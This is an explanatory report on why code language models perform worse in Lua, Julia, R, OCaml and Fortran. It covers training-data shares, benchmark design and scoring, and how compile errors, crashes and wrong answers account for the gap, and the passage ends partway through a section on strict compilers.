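# Why code language models do worse in Lua, Julia, R, OCaml and Fortran, and what their errors show

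## Low-resource programming languages and how code models are trained and scored

A code language model is a large language model that writes computer programs. A user describes a task in ordinary English or supplies the opening lines of a function, and the model produces the code. These models learn mostly from public source code, which includes millions of projects in Python and Java but far fewer in Lua, Julia, R, OCaml or Fortran. Models also solve fewer problems in these five languages, by a margin reported in the next section. Researchers call such languages low-resource, though their cutoffs differ.

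### How much code there is

The usual measure of how much public code a language has is its share of The Stack v2, a corpus covering 619 languages. BigCode, an open research collaboration run by Hugging Face and ServiceNow, released it in 2024. *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025) uses the corpus to define a low-resource language as one that accounts for at most 0.5% of publicly available code. The paper reports that JavaScript makes up 17.04% of the corpus and Python 3.56%, compared with 0.53% for Lua, 0.35% for R, 0.10% for Julia and 0.07% for Fortran. It counts Lua as low-resource even though Lua is slightly above the threshold. It also reports that ten of the 619 languages make up over 90% of the data.

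The same paper also gives the corpus sizes as about 200 GB for Python and about 2 GB each for Julia and Fortran. That is a ratio of 100 to 1, while 3.56% to 0.10% is about 36 to 1, because the two sets of figures describe different versions of the corpus. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), who built the corpus, list two sizes for each language in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*. The first is the size after they removed near-identical files, and the second, smaller size is after they also removed machine-generated code, data dumps and files with very long lines. The percentages match the first list and the gigabytes match the second, although Fortran in the second list is closer to 4 GB than 2.

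The table shows the two lists side by side. The last column gives the number of public GitHub repositories, which Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, collected on 2 July 2025.

| Language | Share of corpus | Deduplicated (GB) | Filtered for training (GB) | GitHub repositories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 17.04% | 1,115 | 200 | no count |
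| Java | 8.38% | 548 | 200 | 18,700,000 |
| Python | 3.56% | 233 | 192 | 21,500,000 |
| Lua | 0.53% | 33.9 | 15.2 | 517,000 |
| R | 0.35% | 22.4 | 19.1 | 981,000 |
| Julia | 0.10% | 6.1 | 1.8 | 81,000 |
| Fortran | 0.07% | 4.7 | 3.6 | no count |

The percentages are correct only if the total is about 6.5 TB, the combined size of the 32 popular languages in the corpus paper. BigCode's *The Stack v2*, the corpus's own description page, gives 32.1 TB for the full deduplicated set, much of it presumably data formats such as JSON and XML. Python would be under 1% of that larger total. The "over 90%" figure also applies only within the 32 languages, and two of the ten languages it counts are HTML and Markdown, which few people would call programming languages. None of this changes the ratios between languages, which are what matter here.

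OCaml is missing from both papers' lists. The closest available percentage is in *StarCoder* (2023), the paper on BigCode's earlier model, whose training data included 1.03 GB of OCaml, or 0.134%, against 7.875% for Python. For the newer corpus, Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, report only that it has 12 GB of Rust and even less OCaml. Raihan, Newman and Zampieri (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Programming Languages for Code Generation*, merged seven code corpora and found 364,452 OCaml files, between Julia (447,047) and Fortran (271,017). Their counts for Julia and Fortran agree with The Stack v2's, so roughly 0.1% is a fair guess for OCaml's share.

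Their list also has a separate entry, "Fortran Free Form", with another 352,647 files. Free form is the layout that modern Fortran uses. The Stack v2's Fortran row matches only the other Fortran entry, so the 0.07% probably leaves out most of the Fortran that people write today.

The order of the languages within the low-resource group means little, because it changes with the measure used. R has nearly twice as many repositories as Lua, but Lua has 50% more bytes in the deduplicated corpus. After filtering, R is ahead again. Giagnorio and colleagues count about 18,000 R repositories and 19,000 Lua repositories with ten or more stars, a rough sign that somebody found the project useful. Julia has more data than Fortran before filtering and half as much after it. The filters removed only about 4% of Julia's files but 70% of its bytes, so a few enormous files must have made up most of the total.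 The method of identifying a language also seems to matter. R grew 75-fold, from 0.3 GB in the first version of The Stack to 22.4 GB in the second, while the popular languages together grew about sevenfold. Between the two versions, BigCode switched from file extensions to a classifier, which may account for part of the jump.

Hugging Face released The Stack v3 in 2026, with 15.9 TB of training code in 713 languages from a crawl that ended in August 2025. Its documentation still warns that widely used languages are heavily overrepresented. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, the team building v3 found that a bug had made The Stack v2 discard more files than intended. The v2 figures are therefore somewhat low, and nobody has published by how much for each language.

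Because the counts are so uncertain, studies differ on which languages they call low-resource. Joel, Wu and Fard (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-based Code Generation*, define the term by low availability online and include Rust, Swift and Ruby, two of which have more than three million developers each. Raihan and colleagues put Ruby in their top tier, tenth of 646 languages. They class R, Lua and Rust as medium, and Julia, OCaml and Fortran as low. Their tiers are nominally based on token counts, but every published token count is the number of files times 10,000, so in effect they rank languages by number of files. Lozhkov and colleagues list Lua among 17 "widely used" languages and, elsewhere in the same paper, among the low-resource ones. Agnostics uses a numeric threshold.

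No-resource languages come below all of these. They are so new or so private that a model's training data contains almost none of their code. Giagnorio and colleagues study two of them, Gleam, with 2,900 repositories, and MoonBit, with 400. Before March 2024, around when the training data of several models they tested ends, Gleam had 560 and MoonBit had 7.

### The five languages

The five languages differ in when they check types. Every value in a program has a type, such as whole number or text. Some languages check that the types fit together before the program starts, while others detect a mismatch only when the line containing it runs.

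Lua is a small scripting language that developers embed in larger programs, especially video games. Joel and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.6 million users. Lua checks types only when a program runs, and its code looks a little like Python or JavaScript, but list indexes start at 1.

Julia is popular with scientists and engineers who need fast numerical code. It looks like a cross between Python and MATLAB. Julia compiles each function shortly before first use, but here too most type errors appear only when the program runs.

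R is a statistics language, common in data analysis and teaching, that does not check types before a program runs. *Do Current Language Models Support Code Intelligence for R Programming Language?* (Zhao and Fard, 2024) traces R's syntax to S, an older statistics language, and its underlying behavior to Scheme. The paper stresses that R programmers write in two rather different dialects, base R and the "tidyverse".

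OCaml is a functional language, meaning its programs consist mostly of functions that compute new values instead of changing old ones. Its users include compiler writers, software verification researchers and some financial firms. OCaml checks all types before a program runs, and programmers usually don't have to write them down. Its closest well-known relative is Microsoft's F#.

Fortran dates from the 1950s and is still widely used in weather forecasting, climate modeling and physics. Its compiler checks types before the program runs. Modern Fortran handles whole arrays much as MATLAB does, and its variable declarations resemble C's.

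### How a model learns a language

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The model predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a stretch of text or code, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to make the right token a little more likely. This is repeated over trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the data or check that the code works, but pretraining does need ordinary code in bulk. A model learns to close a Lua block with `end` because its training data contains an enormous number of Lua blocks that close that way.

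The amount of training data a model gets in each language also depends on its developers' choices. Lozhkov and colleagues trained three StarCoder2 models, with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters, and reasoned that a small model has limited capacity to divide among languages. They therefore trained the two smaller ones on repository code from only 17 widely used languages. These included Lua and R but not Julia, OCaml or Fortran, which appeared only in some small supplementary datasets. Only the largest model was trained on all 619 languages, and the 600 or so additional ones added just 250 billion tokens to a set that already had 525 billion. A language's share of a published corpus may therefore differ from its share of a given model's training data, and most commercial developers do not disclose their training data at all.

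A pretrained model continues text, so it may well follow a question with another question. To make it more helpful, developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples, typically requests paired with good answers. Fine-tuning for a particular language requires correct programs in that language and someone competent to judge them, and Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues point out that such people are hard to find for low-resource languages. Giagnorio and colleagues found that more pretraining on a new language harms the ability of a model that has already been fine-tuned to follow instructions.

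Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards doesn't need example solutions. The model writes several programs for the same problem, a checker runs each one against tests, and training makes the programs that passed more likely and those that failed less likely. Using this method for Fortran still requires a Fortran compiler, a test harness (the software that compiles, runs and grades each program) and a collection of problems whose tests can be run on a Fortran program. Finding suitable tests is a real obstacle, because many problem collections write them as Python statements that call a Python function. The method can also fail with weak models, because if every attempt at a problem fails, they all earn zero reward and training has no better program to favor.

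Low-resource languages are short of raw code for pretraining, vetted examples for fine-tuning, and working tests and tools for reinforcement learning. The training experiments covered later address whether these shortages cause the gap in performance.

### How researchers score the result

The standard score is pass@1, the share of problems for which a single attempt by the model passes every test. Because a model's output is partly random, researchers often average the results of several attempts per problem. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues use 20 attempts at a low "temperature", the setting that controls how much the output varies.

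Suppose a benchmark has four problems and a model makes five attempts at each. It solves the first problem five times, the second three times, the third once and the fourth never. Its pass@1 is 45%, because 9 of its 20 attempts succeed. Pass@5 counts a problem as solved if any of the five attempts succeeds, so here it is 75%. Pass@1 is closer to what programmers experience when they ask once and use the result.

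Pass@1 gives no partial credit. The problems that Wu and colleagues used had a median of 22 tests, and a program that passed 21 of 22 would score the same as an empty file. Pass@1 is also noisy on small benchmarks. One of the sets that Giagnorio and colleagues used has 154 problems. For a model that solves about half of them on one attempt each, the standard error is about four percentage points, so a gap of two or three points between languages may be due to chance.

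To get the score, the harness saves the program to a file, compiles it if the language requires that, runs it on each test input and compares the output with the expected answer. A program can fail at any of these steps, and there are four outcomes that researchers usually tell apart:

- It does not compile. The compiler rejects the code, and no test ever runs.
- It crashes. The program starts, then stops with an error, for instance because it calls a function that does not exist.
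- It gives a wrong answer. The program finishes normally and prints something other than the expected output.
- It runs out of time. The program loops forever or is merely too slow, and the harness stops it. Wu and colleagues allow ten seconds per test.

Time limits can also apply to compiling. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues set one partly because Julia has macros, pieces of code that generate other code, and a faulty macro can expand forever.

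The same mistake can cause a compile error, a runtime error or no error, depending on the language. Suppose a program reads the number 3 from its input as text and adds 4 without converting it. OCaml and Fortran compilers reject the program. Julia and R run it but crash at the addition. Lua converts the text automatically and prints 7, the correct answer. Differences in compile failures across languages therefore depend as much on when each language checks for mistakes as on how many the model made.

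The failure category also doesn't distinguish mistakes about the language from mistakes in logic. Lua lists normally start at 1, so a program that treats the first item as number 0 may run to the end and print a wrong total. The harness files it under wrong answers even though its method is sound, alongside programs whose method would fail in any language. To tell the two apart, a person or another model has to read the code.

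## The same problems set in many languages

Researchers have to give a model the same problems in Lua and Python to measure how much worse it is at Lua. Otherwise, a low Lua score could just mean that the Lua problems were harder. McEval, a 2024 benchmark covering 40 languages, has this flaw because its tasks differ from language to language. Giagnorio and colleagues also counted only about 50 tasks per language, fewer than ten of them hard.

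Researchers set the same problems in many languages in two ways. Some translate a function's signature and its tests into each language, while others ask the model for a complete program and check only what it prints.

### Translating functions and their tests

*MultiPL-E* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2022) translated two collections of Python exercises into other programming languages. HumanEval has 164 hand-written problems, and MBPP has about 400 short ones. Each problem has a description, a function signature (the line that names the function and its inputs) and unit tests, which call the function on chosen values and check the results.

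For each of 18 other languages, including Lua, Julia and R but not OCaml or Fortran, the team wrote a small translator. It converts the description, the signature and the tests, plus the types where a language requires them. The translators can be short because they don't have to translate solutions, which the model writes itself. Lua's is 43 lines of code, R's is 98 and Julia's is 125.

One MBPP task asks for a function that identifies non-prime numbers. In Python the function is called `is_not_prime`, and the tests check that it returns `False` for 2 and `True` for 10. A Lua version of the prompt would look like this:

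```lua
-- Write a function to identify non-prime numbers.
local function is_not_prime(n)
```

The Lua tests would call the function on 2 and 10 and check that it returns `false` and `true`. The model has to write the rest without being told to use Lua, so it must infer the language from the comment marks and the signature.

Lists are harder to translate than numbers. A Python list could become an R vector, which holds values of one kind and cannot contain other vectors, or an R list, which can hold anything. Vectors are far more common in real R code, so the R translator uses one whenever the values allow it. Comparing results also takes care, because Lua's ordinary `==` treats two separate tables with identical contents as unequal, and a correct function would fail a test that used it. Cassano and colleagues therefore had the tests compare lists item by item.

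The researchers tested OpenAI's Codex, Salesforce's CodeGen and Meta's InCoder, whose scores are now only of historical interest. Codex was the strongest, with a pass@1 of 45.9% on HumanEval in Python. It scored 2.3 points higher in JavaScript, a difference that could be due to chance, and above 40% in eight more languages. The researchers were surprised that these included Lua, which made up 0.2% of activity on GitHub but was Codex's ninth-best language out of 19. Codex did better on average in popular languages, and whether a language requires type annotations made no overall difference.

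### Judging whole programs by what they print

Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues use the same non-prime task to show the other approach. Their program reads a whole number and prints `True` if it is non-prime and `False` otherwise. Each test pairs an input with the expected output, such as `2` with `False` or `10` with `True`. Since the tests contain no code, one checker works for every language. To add a language, a researcher writes a few lines specifying how the harness installs it and runs a file, which made it easy to include OCaml and Fortran.

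This approach also has drawbacks. The model's program must now read and interpret text input, which is much harder in some languages than in others. R has three interfaces for reading input, according to Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues, and only one portable way to read what the harness sends. The converted problems can also keep Python conventions, such as printing a truth value as `True`. Lua and Julia print `true`, R prints `TRUE` and Fortran prints `T`, so under an exact comparison an otherwise correct program in any of these languages fails unless it explicitly prints `True` as instructed.

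Ag-LiveCodeBench-X is a benchmark built from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems that researchers normally use to test models in Python. Version 5.0 of LiveCodeBench has 880 problems, of which 381 come with Python starter code. Ag-LiveCodeBench-X uses the other 499, which needed no translation because they specify what the program should read and print.

Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LCB*, kept the rest as well, using software that rewrites each function call as plain text. A list becomes a line of numbers separated by spaces, and a grid becomes a row count followed by its rows. They cover 12 popular languages but none of the five in this report, though they plan to add R and Julia.

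### Nine languages and four models

In June 2026, Giagnorio and colleagues published a comparison that used translated functions. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B and Qwen 3 32B, all released between May 2024 and April 2025. The languages were Python and Java (high-resource); R, Lua, Haskell, Julia and Racket (low-resource); and Gleam and MoonBit (no-resource).

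The problems came from HumanEval, MBPP and a new set called McEval-Hard. HumanEval had 154 problems available in all nine languages, and MBPP had 355. To build McEval-Hard, the researchers pooled McEval's 385 hard tasks from all 40 languages and removed those that lacked tests, repeated another task or made sense in only one language. They translated the remaining 227 into all nine languages, using ChatGPT for first drafts and correcting these by hand. Each model wrote 66,240 programs, ten for every problem in each language.

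Average pass@1 across models and benchmarks was 79% in high-resource languages, 62% in low-resource languages and 9% in no-resource languages. The table gives the two OpenAI models' scores on McEval-Hard, in percent.

| Language | Group | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | high-resource | 77.7 | 88.9 |
| Java | high-resource | 59.3 | 86.4 |
| R | low-resource | 55.0 | 80.1 |
| Lua | low-resource | 65.4 | 69.1 |
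| Haskell | low-resource | 53.8 | 84.0 |
| Julia | low-resource | 52.4 | 73.2 |
| Racket | low-resource | 32.3 | 52.1 |
| Gleam | no-resource | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| MoonBit | no-resource | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The groups' scores overlap a good deal, except for those of the no-resource languages. GPT-4o did better in Lua than in Java, which has about 36 times as many public repositories. o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, scored only a few points lower in Haskell than in Java.

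Models also did better in Lua than in R in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, even though R has nearly twice as many repositories. The exception, shown in the table, was o3-mini, which scored 11 points higher in R on McEval-Hard. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that Lua benefits from its resemblance to Python. They may be right, but the deduplicated Stack v2 has more Lua than R, so the amount of data could also explain the gap. The scores alone are not enough to separate the two explanations.

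### Contest problems

The gap looks much larger on Ag-LiveCodeBench-X. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues tested a range of models with reasoning switched off, before doing any training of their own. The table gives pass@1 in percent, with a dash where their tables have no score.

| Model | Python | Lua | Julia | R | OCaml | Fortran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 21 | 1 | 3 | 2 | – | – |
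| Phi 4 Mini | 20 | 8 | 8 | 5 | – | – |
| Qwen 3 4B | 34 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 17 | 8 | 5 | 8 | – | – |
| Qwen 3 8B | 34 | 11 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek Coder V2 Lite 16B | – | 13 | 12 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Qwen 3 32B | – | 22 | 26 | 17 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | – | 25 | 22 | 13 | 7 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | – | – | – | 6 | 6 |

Qwen 3 4B solved 34% of the problems in Python, about a third as many in Lua, Julia or R, and almost none in OCaml or Fortran. The problems were the same in every language, so the model can evidently produce the right algorithm for many of the ones it failed in Fortran.

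A larger model helped in some languages and not in others. Qwen 3 32B scored about twice as high as the 4B version in Lua and more than twice as high in Julia, but it stayed at 2% in OCaml and 1% in Fortran. DeepSeek Coder V2 Lite, an older model with 16 billion parameters, scored higher in both. Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's leading models when it came out in May 2025, scored 6% in each, about the same as DeepSeek Coder V2 Lite. With reasoning switched on, Sonnet 4 reached 12% in Fortran.

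These scores are for models from 2023 to 2025. In February 2026, Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues still described the benchmark as challenging for frontier models, but the table does not show how well models perform at the end of that year.

### Why harder problems usually widen the gap

One reason is that harder problems need longer programs, which offer more chances to make a mistake about the language. Suppose a model gets one line in a thousand wrong in Python and one in fifty in Lua, and that any wrong line makes the program fail. With five lines, 99.5% of its Python programs and 90% of its Lua programs avoid such mistakes. With fifty lines, the figures are 95% and 36%. Real mistakes aren't independent (a model that can't write correct Fortran code for reading input will fail whenever a problem requires it), but length still has an effect.

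Easy problems also require very little knowledge of the language. In Giagnorio and colleagues' tests, the models had seen almost no Gleam or MoonBit code, yet they scored up to 20% in these languages on MBPP. None scored above 1.1% in either language on McEval-Hard. One MBPP task asks for the volume of a cube. The prompt supplies the MoonBit signature, so the model only has to multiply the side length by itself twice, in a line that would look the same in Java.

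Finally, harder problems depend more on what a language provides. Contest solutions in Python rely heavily on dictionaries, which look up a value by its key. Fortran has no built-in dictionary, so a Fortran program has to implement the search itself, which makes the solution to the same problem longer and more intricate than in Python.

The gap does not always widen, though. The next table shows Python's average lead, in points, over each of three languages across the four models in Giagnorio and colleagues' study.

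| Language | HumanEval | MBPP | McEval-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lua | 11 | 15 | 14 |
| Julia | 17 | 9 | 22 |
| R | 29 | 20 | 21 |

From HumanEval to McEval-Hard, Python's lead over Julia grew for all four models and its lead over Lua grew for three, but its lead over R shrank for all four. R's trouble on HumanEval therefore presumably comes from something other than difficulty. It may come from the translation, since R has both vectors and lists, which give a model two ways to represent the same Python value. Cassano and colleagues had already noticed that R was among the languages where translating the examples and Python terminology in the prompt made the most difference to Codex's results.

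Cassano and colleagues found MBPP easier than HumanEval, but three years later all four of the newer models scored lower on MBPP than on HumanEval in Python. The MBPP prompts contain no worked examples, so some of the remaining failures may come from vague descriptions. These would be equally vague in any language, so such failures lower the Python score and leave less room for a gap between Python and the other languages.

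The much larger gap on Ag-LiveCodeBench-X is also partly due to format. A HumanEval prompt includes a correct function signature, while a contest problem requires the model to set up the whole program and read the input. Because the two benchmarks differ in both difficulty and format, the size of each effect is unknown.

### Strength in Python does not carry over evenly

A Python score would be a fair guide to a model's performance in other languages if every model lost a similar share of its ability outside Python. Ivanova and colleagues tested this with 22 models, running two of OpenAI's open models at two levels of reasoning effort, for 24 entries in total. They used only problems published from February to May 2025, to reduce the chance that a model had seen the answers, and averaged ten runs. Mean pass@1 was highest in Python, at 48%, followed by Java and C++ at about 44%, and lowest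 in Scala, at under 29%.

The averages hide large differences between models. A selection, in percent:

| Model | Python | Java | JavaScript | Go | Rust | Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 71.1 | 70.4 | 70.5 | 69.9 | 70.5 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 74.0 | 73.9 | 67.0 | 56.7 | 47.7 | 57.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 66.3 | 67.8 | 64.6 | 55.0 | 63.1 | 62.3 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 64.4 | 40.8 | 10.8 | 11.5 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
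| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 27.5 | 30.5 | 6.3 | 23.9 | 24.7 | 24.5 |

Qwen3 leads the DeepSeek model by about eight points in Python but trails it by 15 in Rust. The gap between languages is most extreme for Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B, which nearly matches DeepSeek-R1 in Python but solves under 3% of the same problems in Rust. Ivanova and colleagues attribute this to training without explicit attention to several languages. Whatever the cause, the model can clearly work out solutions that it cannot express in Rust.

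GPT-OSS-120B, by contrast, did as well in Rust as in Python, although The Stack v2 has only about as much Rust as Lua. So a shortage of code, at least at that level, doesn't have to produce a large gap. This benchmark can't show whether the same would hold for Julia or Fortran, which have a few gigabytes each.

### How a weak filter reversed the ranking

The strongest models appear to be better at Julia and R than at Python on one benchmark, *AutoCodeBench* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It has 3,920 problems spread evenly over 20 languages and was built with almost no human labor. A language model wrote solutions based on real code, a harness ran them to get the expected outputs, and the model then wrote a problem to match each solution. For 14 of the languages, including Julia and R, the team translated material from more popular languages.

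Claude Opus 4, with reasoning, scored higher in Julia (55.5%) and R (52.5%) than in Python (40.3%). The small Qwen 3 4B followed the usual pattern, scoring higher in Python (27.6%) than in R (23.7%) and Julia (20.0%).

The likely cause is a step meant to remove easy problems. The team had a fairly weak model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, attempt each problem ten times, and discarded the problem if all ten attempts passed. This removed about a quarter of the Python problems. In a language the model knows badly, it will sometimes get the syntax wrong even on a trivial problem, and one failure in ten attempts is enough to keep the problem in the benchmark.

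A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a strong model solves 55 of 100 problems in both Python and Julia, including all 25 easy ones. If the filter removes all 25 easy problems in Python but only five of them in Julia, the model's score drops to 30 out of 75 (40%) in Python and 50 out of 95 (53%) in Julia. These scores are close to Opus 4's real ones, although the model in the example is equally good at both languages.

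Chou and colleagues noticed the effect and gave this explanation for it. AutoCodeBench can still rank models within a language, but its scores can't reliably show whether a model is better at Python or Julia, particularly since the problems in the two languages are different. Six annotators checked problems in only six languages, which did not include Julia or R, and judged 87.6% of them to be valid.

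### Unidiomatic tasks, test software and leaked solutions

Translated benchmarks have a bias that filtering can't remove, because they measure how well a model does Python programmers' exercises in other languages. Cassano and colleagues name this as the main threat to their own results. People use R to analyze tables of data and Fortran to simulate physical systems, and few would choose either language for a contest problem about rearranging letters. Giagnorio and colleagues removed the tasks that suited only one language, which made their comparison fairer but left out what is most distinctive about each language. It's unclear which way this biases the scores. A model might do better on ordinary R work, since most R code on GitHub does that kind of work, or worse, since it depends on knowing many specialized packages.

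The software around the model can substantially affect its scores. When Ivanova and colleagues repeated published Python tests of the same models on the same problems, their scores differed from the originals by about three points on average, and in two cases by eight or more. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's JavaScript score in the table above also looks more like a fault in the setup than a gap in knowledge. The model got 6.3% in JavaScript but 28.8% in TypeScript, which is JavaScript with types added, and the smaller 14B version got 22.6% in JavaScript. Ivanova and colleagues warn that a model may fail because it misreads the input format or ignores the output rules.

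Small choices in the prompt can also affect scores. Cassano and colleagues found that Codex's Perl score fell eight points when the prompt no longer named the function's inputs. Switching from single-line to multi-line comments raised Codex's Racket score by 1.9 points and lowered its PHP score by 3.1.

Even the version of a language can affect whether a program passes. MultiPL-E translated its problems for Lua 5.3, while Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues ran Lua programs with LuaJIT, which follows the older Lua 5.1. Lua 5.3 uses `//` for whole-number division, as Python does, but LuaJIT rejects it as a syntax error. A correct Lua 5.3 program that contains `7 // 2` would therefore fail under LuaJIT.

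Leaked solutions are harder to detect. HumanEval has been public since 2021, and contest participants post their answers online, mostly in popular languages. A model trained on a Python solution may reproduce it, which raises its Python score and makes the gap between languages look larger than it is. Ivanova and colleagues found that scores were higher on older problems and fell in steps around the dates when the models' training data ended. They report that the signs of leakage differ by language.

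Cassano and colleagues argued in 2022 that leakage had mattered little for Codex, because it did just as well in several languages for which their translated problems were new. This doesn't fully rule out leakage, since a model that memorized the method from Python could reuse it in JavaScript. Many of the 499 problems in Ag-LiveCodeBench-X are older than Qwen 3, so the 34% that Qwen 3 4B scored in Python may include some memorized answers. The number is unknown, but a few points either way would still leave Python far ahead of Lua, Julia and R.

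## What compilers and tests report when the code fails

The harness that computes pass@1 also records the step at which each program failed. Several research teams publish these records, which cover tens of thousands of programs and are collected without anyone reading the code. The figures are easy to misread, partly because error percentages can be calculated in two ways and compilers differ in what they check.

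### Error rates and error shares

The rate of an error is its frequency among all the programs a model wrote. Its share is its frequency among the failures only.

- rate = programs with the error ÷ all programs
- share = programs with the error ÷ failed programs

An error type's share of failures equals its rate among all programs divided by (1 − pass@1), so the same rate gives a larger share in a model that solves more problems. If 10% of a model's programs don't compile, compile errors make up 12.5% of its failures when it solves 20% of the problems, and half when it solves 80%.

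Real data show the same effect. *Perish or Flourish?* (Lang, Lang and colleagues, 2026) tested three OpenAI models on 721 problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, in Haskell, OCaml, Scala and Java. Haskell is a functional language like OCaml, Scala mixes the functional style with Java's, and Java served as the baseline. Each model made one attempt per problem, and GPT-5 ran with reasoning switched off. The paper sorts failures into compile errors, failed tests and timeouts, so any crashes must be among the failed tests. All figures are percentages, and the last column is the compile-error rate divided by the failure rate.

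| Language | Model | Passed | Failed a test | Did not compile | Timed out | Compile errors among failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCaml | GPT-3.5 | 9.4 | 43.1 | 43.1 | 4.3 | 48 |
| OCaml | GPT-4o | 36.2 | 39.1 | 21.1 | 3.6 | 33 |
| OCaml | GPT-5 | 52.2 | 33.4 | 13.7 | 0.7 | 29 |
| Haskell | GPT-3.5 | 14.2 | 50.2 | 25.5 | 10.1 | 30 |
| Haskell | GPT-4o | 27.2 | 45.1 | 21.4 | 6.4 | 29 |
| Haskell | GPT-5 | 42.3 | 32.6 | 24.3 | 0.8 | 42 |
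| Scala | GPT-3.5 | 19.3 | 65.5 | 14.0 | 1.3 | 17 |
| Scala | GPT-4o | 38.8 | 51.6 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 16 |
| Scala | GPT-5 | 58.4 | 32.4 | 9.3 | 0.0 | 22 |
| Java | GPT-3.5 | 22.2 | 57.3 | 10.4 | 10.1 | 13 |
| Java | GPT-4o | 43.7 | 43.0 | 6.2 | 7.1 | 11 |
| Java | GPT-5 | 61.1 | 27.5 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 12 |

(At one point the paper's text gives 36.2% and 52.16% as Scala's pass rates. These are OCaml's, as its results table and a later comparison in the text both show.)

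In OCaml, the proportion of programs that failed to compile fell from 43.1% with GPT-3.5 to 13.7% with GPT-5, and compile errors fell from 48% to 29% of failures. In Haskell, 25.5% of programs failed to compile with GPT-3.5 and 24.3% with GPT-5, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 721 programs. Compile errors' share of Haskell failures still rose from 30% to 42%, because GPT-5 failed far fewer tests and almost never ran out of time. The higher share therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 is worse than GPT-3.5 at writing Haskell that compiles.

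In Scala the rate fell by a third while the share rose from 17% to 22%. Java's rate more than halved, but its share stayed at about 12%. The rate is therefore better for comparing models or estimating how often a programmer will run into an error. The share is useful for deciding what to fix next in a particular model.

### Which errors account for the gap

In all four languages, GPT-5 failed tests more often than it wrote code that didn't compile. But when OCaml and Haskell are each compared with Java, the difference in compile errors is about as large as the whole gap in pass rates. GPT-5's pass rate was 9.0 points lower in OCaml than in Java. Compile errors were 9.1 points more common in OCaml and failed tests 5.9 points more common, while timeouts were 6.0 points less common. Between Haskell and Java, the gap in pass rates was 18.8 points and the difference in compile errors was 19.7.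 In both comparisons, the differences in failed tests and timeouts roughly cancel out.

Among the programs that compiled, GPT-5 got 60% right in OCaml and 64% in Java, and GPT-4o got 46% right in OCaml and 47% in Java. This comparison probably favors OCaml slightly, because the programs that compile are likely to be the shorter ones, written for easier problems.

Lang and colleagues attribute the compile errors to a lack of Haskell and OCaml code in the training data. Their comparison is fairer than one between OCaml and Python would be, because all four languages check types before a program runs. But LeetCode doesn't support Haskell or OCaml, so the researchers wrote software that generated starter code for them from LeetCode's Python templates. An awkward function signature in that starter code could cause compile errors unrelated to the training data. The failed tests are also somewhat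 uncertain, because GPT-4o wrote many of the tests, and a wrong expected answer would make a correct program fail in any language.

Ivanova and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 12 languages. Wrong answers were the largest category for nearly every model and language, including Python. C++, Java, Rust and Go had many more compile errors than Python did. Crashes were much more frequent in Java, C# and Go than in Python. The researchers link this to reading input, since programs in these languages have to convert text to numbers explicitly. Timeouts were more common in models trained to reason at length. They published the breakdown as charts, so it's hard to say exactly how much of each gap is due to compile errors.

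In *PROBE*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) ran six models on 1,651 programming-contest problems in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust, with five attempts per problem. They counted outcomes test by test, so a program that passes eight of its ten tests adds eight successes and two failures, while one that doesn't compile adds ten failures. The table shows results for three of the models, in percent.

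| Model | Language | Passed | Wrong output | Timed out | Crashed | Did not compile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | Python | 70 | 23 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | C++ | 68 | 25 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Rust | 67 | 21 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Python | 44 | 37 | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | C++ | 42 | 38 | 7 | 2 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Rust | 34 | 24 | 7 | 7 | 29 |
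| Qwen2.5 14B | Python | 38 | 34 | 10 | 17 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | C++ | 35 | 32 | 5 | 3 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Rust | 24 | 17 | 4 | 13 | 42 |

Across the six models, compile errors ranged from 6% to 42% in Rust and never exceeded 1% in Python. GPT-4.1 mini did almost as well in Rust as in Python, but the smaller models did much worse in Rust, mostly because their code didn't compile. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that the small models have seen too little Rust to learn its rules. But the same models also had many compile errors in C++, even though a lot of C++ code is public.

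Compile errors also became more common on harder problems. Averaged over the five languages, they rose from 13% of outcomes on the easiest problems to 39% on the hardest for Qwen2.5 14B, and from 2% to 10% for GPT-4.1 mini. This fits the earlier point about program length, since the researchers estimated difficulty from the length and complexity of human-written Python solutions.

### What a strict compiler hides

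Qwen2.5 14B gave the wrong output on 34% of tests in Python but only 17% in Rust. The Rust figure is lower because many of the Rust programs never ran, so their logic was never tested, not because the model was better at algorithms in Rust.

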